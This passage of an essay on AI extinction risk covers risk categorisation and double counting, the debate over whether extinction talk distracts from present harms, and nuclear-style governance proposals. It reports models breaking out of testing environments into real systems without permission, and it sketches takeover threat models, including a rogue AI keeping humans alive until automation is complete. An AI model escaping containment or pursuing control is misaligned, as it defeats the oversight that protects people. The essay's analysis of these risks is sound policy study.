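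"Malicious AI" is also a broader category than its name suggests. Cribb quotes a passage where the commissioners include loss of control to AI systems with their own goals, which is rogue AI rather than malicious use. If the Commission had counted biological weapons under pandemics instead of AI, the risk from AI would have looked smaller and pandemics might have counted as a potential extinction risk too, even though the actual danger would have been the same.

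### Counting the same disaster twice

An invented example shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 3 percent from AI, 2 percent from pandemics and 1 percent from nuclear war. These add up to 6 percent. But suppose 1 percentage point of the AI risk comes from an AI-made pandemic and half a point from a nuclear war that AI starts. The sum then counts those 1.5 points twice, so the true total is 4.5 percent if nothing else overlaps.

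Sorting disasters by either initiating cause or means of harm counts each one once. An AI-made pandemic falls under AI if sorted by cause, because AI set it off, and under pandemics if sorted by means of harm, because a disease did the killing.

| Chance of extinction, in percent (invented) | With double counting | By initiating cause | By means of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
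| **Pandemics** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Nuclear war** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

AI makes up two-thirds of the risk if scenarios are sorted by what initiates them, but one-third, less than pandemics, if they are sorted by the means of harm. Two people who agree on every scenario and its probability could therefore still disagree about which danger is largest.

Initiating causes can be hard to identify. In a hypothetical case, terrorists have a 10 percent chance of making a deadly virus on their own and a 30 percent chance with a chatbot. If they use the chatbot and succeed, AI didn't supply the motive, and they might have succeeded without it. One reasonable answer is to attribute to AI only the 20 percentage points it added. The laboratory trials of novices are meant to measure this kind of difference, so better trials would help in dividing the risk between AI and pandemics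 as well as in judging the danger.

Overlapping figures are still suitable for estimating what prevention would achieve. In the invented example, preventing every AI disaster would reduce the total from 4.5 to 1.5 percent, and preventing every pandemic would reduce it to 2.5 percent. Both calculations include the AI-made pandemic, since either measure would stop it, so adding the two benefits together would count it twice. Even the separate figures may overstate the benefits, because a rogue AI that couldn't use a virus might find another weapon.

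The Lancet Commission's 17 totals have the same problem. The Commission calculated each one separately, and Dockrill warns that adding them would count overlapping health problems more than once.

The tournament's totals don't show how its forecasters dealt with mixed cases. The superforecasters' median figures for catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards such as asteroids add up to 7.98 percent, less than their figure of 9.05 percent for all catastrophes. Counting many disasters under two headings should make the sum larger than the total, but a smaller sum doesn't prove that the figures for AI and pandemics are free of overlap. Other causes could account for the difference and hide some double counting. Medians also don't have to add up, because the middle forecast for each danger may come from a different person.

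RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. That list treats AI as a separate hazard, on the same level as the other two dangers in the Statement. But in RAND's 2025 study, AI causes deaths through nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, which makes it closer to an amplifier of other hazards.

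The 2024 assessment was written to help FEMA, the federal disaster agency, respond to a law on global catastrophic risks. For much of FEMA's work, the means of harm matters more than the initiating cause, since patients need the same hospital beds whether or not AI designed the virus. But officials who want to stop AI from designing such a virus need to know the initiating cause.

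## Should AI extinction risk share priority with pandemics and nuclear war?

A government could accept that AI might kill everyone and still decide that other dangers should come first. On the day the Statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that they were not convinced AI extinction risk belonged among the global priorities. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton.

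### Is it urgent?

Lazar and colleagues mainly argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. In May 2023, COVID-19 was still spreading, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war "an imminent threat", and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They questioned whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, Lazar and colleagues argued, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for eliminating them. But Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, harms that AI was already causing or was sure to worsen, such as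 inequality and the loss of freedom, should come first.

They also thought that the Statement implied a rogue AI, and that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same damage much sooner. The warning about emphasis is fair, but the Statement's phrase "extinction from AI" covers both, and the Overview lists malicious use as one of its four causes.

Defenders of the Statement can answer that societies can recover from inequality but not from extinction. That is true, but a permanent dictatorship would also be irreversible, so not every threat to freedom is a lesser risk. The answer is also about how bad extinction would be, which Lazar and colleagues did not dispute.

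A better reply is that a distant danger is already urgent if preparing for it takes longer than the time left. If dangerous AI is 15 years away and the safeguards take 20 years to build, the work should have started five years ago. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs. But starting early helps only if people know enough to do useful work, and Lazar and colleagues doubted that anyone could plan for an unforeseeable advance.

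A company that shut down its data centers alone would leave AI development to rivals who might be less careful, which is the same problem as the arms race described in the Overview. A company therefore has an excuse for not stopping by itself, but it has no such excuse for failing to ask governments to stop everyone.

Lazar and colleagues also said that AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They asked whether a democratic majority anywhere favored building godlike AI. Their point about control supports making AI a priority, because effort is most effective against a danger that people can still choose not to create.

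Other critics doubted that there was a danger to prioritize. A week after the Statement, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told his readers that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed, but he hasn't changed his view. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported in September that he also considered the warnings a PR campaign to shape regulation. Yann LeCun shows no sign of softening either. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Dario Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

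Ng said he could not see how AI would cause human extinction. That objection is weaker now that RAND has described possible routes, though RAND also found that they would be very difficult to carry out.

Some people inside the companies have become much more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," which ranks AI above nuclear weapons rather than alongside them.

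Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at almost every mental task.) Samuel Marks said extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees were generally the most worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined in.

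Lazar and colleagues could assume in 2023 that most signatories thought the danger was some way off. These researchers don't, so the demand to stop applies to them directly. Some have gone partway toward meeting it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei also signed, as *What if Anthropic is Right?* (Siegler, 2026) notes. The signatories wanted the means to slow down together, a much weaker measure than closing data centers.

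Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". By contrast, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

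Both have a point. Insiders probably know more about what the next model will do, but whether humanity would survive it also depends on biology, logistics and politics, where they have no special expertise. Marks's remark about senior staff is based on an impression rather than a survey. Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views, but that adds no evidence, because, as Lichtenberg points out, a belief can spread when people see others repeating it, whether or not it is true.

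The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The case for urgency therefore depends on what insiders expect of future systems and how long safeguards would take.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, had already objected to the March 2023 pause letter in a response arguing that imagined catastrophes distract from what companies do to people now. In a passage that Ng quoted, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the response, listed the neglected harms as discrimination, surveillance, a polluted information ecosystem, data theft and labor exploitation. The journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public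 judges risk.

Critics have continued to make this complaint. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic's safety policy had always stressed future catastrophe over the errors and misuse of current chatbots.

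*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument that focusing on extinction risk could draw attention away from more immediate problems. It starts from the fact that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. Rules written for a future superintelligence might also get in the way of rules needed now. For example, restricting the open release of models could keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

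They accept that extinction is possible and that some research on it is worthwhile. They deny only that it should rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. An AI would need people to mine its metals, run its power plants and make its chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines did all of that. Full automation would take a long time, and each major step toward it would give people a chance to intervene. (An AI with bad judgment, or one that didn't care about its own survival, might not wait.)

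Richards and colleagues compare the argument for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But the argument doesn't need an infinite penalty. Among eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction would mean about 30 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance would mean eight. The disagreement is therefore about the probability. The comparison does apply to people who also count trillions of possible future lives, because then even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else.

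Hendrycks answered the distraction argument with "yes/and", though funding work on both kinds of risk is harder than endorsing it. The claim that one worry displaces another is empirical, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or how capable it was of causing them, and in the later experiments how serious those outcomes would be.

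Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

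This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate. The experiments also measured opinions just after reading, not the effect of years of news coverage. Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich news release that public discussion "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

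In the months after the Statement, governments differed in how much they focused on extreme risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The British government devoted its AI summit the next month mostly to extreme risks. Neither event shows what would have happened without the Statement, but they make it hard to argue that officials who worry about extinction automatically ignore AI's other harms.

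### Why warn and keep building?

Lazar and colleagues distrusted company heads who wanted to profit from a dangerous technology and be trusted to guard against it too. This contrast had sharpened by 2026. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) reported that in the same week Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

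A company head might warn of extinction and keep building because the warning is marketing, because rivals would build the technology anyway, or because the benefits seem worth the risk. The behavior looks the same in each case, but some of the people giving warnings had little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic’s valuation". Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

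A cynical motive would not make the claim false. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and listeners should return to what they believed before rather than conclude that the danger is small. Siegler complained in August 2026 that people had become so sure Anthropic was serving itself that they no longer asked whether it was right. Skeptics have interests too. LeCun runs an AI company, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema piece, is a vice president at Google.

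A company's motives matter more when it proposes a remedy. Even if the danger is real, a licensing system may suit large companies that can afford the paperwork. Lazar and colleagues argued that the rules industry leaders were requesting in 2023 would "further cement their power".

CAIS has since criticised Anthropic, whose leader, Amodei, signed its statement on extinction risk. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September by saying that it had "some of the strongest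 safeguards in the industry", City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the new statement within a week. The signatories include Gary Marcus, who had that September dismissed fears of extinction by 2030, and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned of extinction for years. People who disagree about the danger can evidently still agree about a company's conduct.

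### Can nuclear and pandemic policy work for AI?

CAIS has pointed to cooperation on nuclear weapons as a reason for hope. Whether the same methods would work on AI depends on how similar the two hazards are in practice.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls it** | Nine states | Nature and many laboratories | A few companies for the best models, anyone for openly released ones |
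| **Copying** | Every bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium | A pathogen copies itself | A trained model copies like any file but needs chips to run |
| **Detection** | Tests and large fuel plants are hard to hide | A small lab is easy to hide, and an outbreak may be noticed late | Large data centers are visible, but what they compute is not |
| **Civilian benefit** | Electricity and medicine, mostly without bomb-grade material | Vaccines and medical research | Uses across the economy, often from the same model |

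AI most resembles nuclear weapons while a company is training a large model, because training requires many specialized chips in one place. Once trained, the model is more like a pathogen, because one theft or open release can spread copies widely.

In 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan based on the nuclear model, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It compares AI chips to uranium. Governments would track shipments and inventories, and chips could report their location, so that terrorists and small hostile states couldn't collect dangerous numbers of them. Companies would guard their trained models against theft. The plan also borrows from biosecurity. AI companies would screen for malicious use, much as some companies that make DNA to order check for the sequences of known pathogens.

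The plan relies on deterrence to restrain rival powers. Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear states don't attack each other because each expects a devastating reply. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centers. They believe the major powers are already in roughly this position.

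Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already begun, but sabotage of an AI project has to come before the project succeeds, so a state must guess what its rival's computers are doing. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that spies classify both dangerous and harmless projects correctly 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be wrong. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data center on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, which the Statement lists next to AI as a risk. The plan includes building data centers far from cities, more openness about what happens inside them, and clear warnings about what would provoke an attack. These measures would help, but they require rivals to cooperate.

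Narayanan, who had criticized the Statement in 2023, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, and they think people can keep control of it. In their view, limits on the spread of AI would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given capability keeps falling. Such limits would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They would rather make society resilient by placing defenses where harm occurs. For example, a model writing an email can't always distinguish marketing from a scam, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

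Under the nuclear treaty, countries without the bomb agreed not to build one and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. That bargain would also be hard to repeat for AI, because the civilian product may itself be dangerous.

Which approach is better depends largely on how fast the harm arrives. Resilience works when defenders can learn from small failures before they face a large one. If a single system could do irreversible damage before defenders had that chance, keeping it out of the wrong hands, or not building it, would matter more. Kapoor and Narayanan think gradual harm is much more likely, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are planning for sudden harm.

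Small failures have already happened. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. These incidents most closely resemble accidental leaks from a virus laboratory. Biosafety has familiar remedies for such leaks, including stricter containment for more dangerous work and prompt reports to an outside authority, and neither of these requires an estimate of the chance of extinction.
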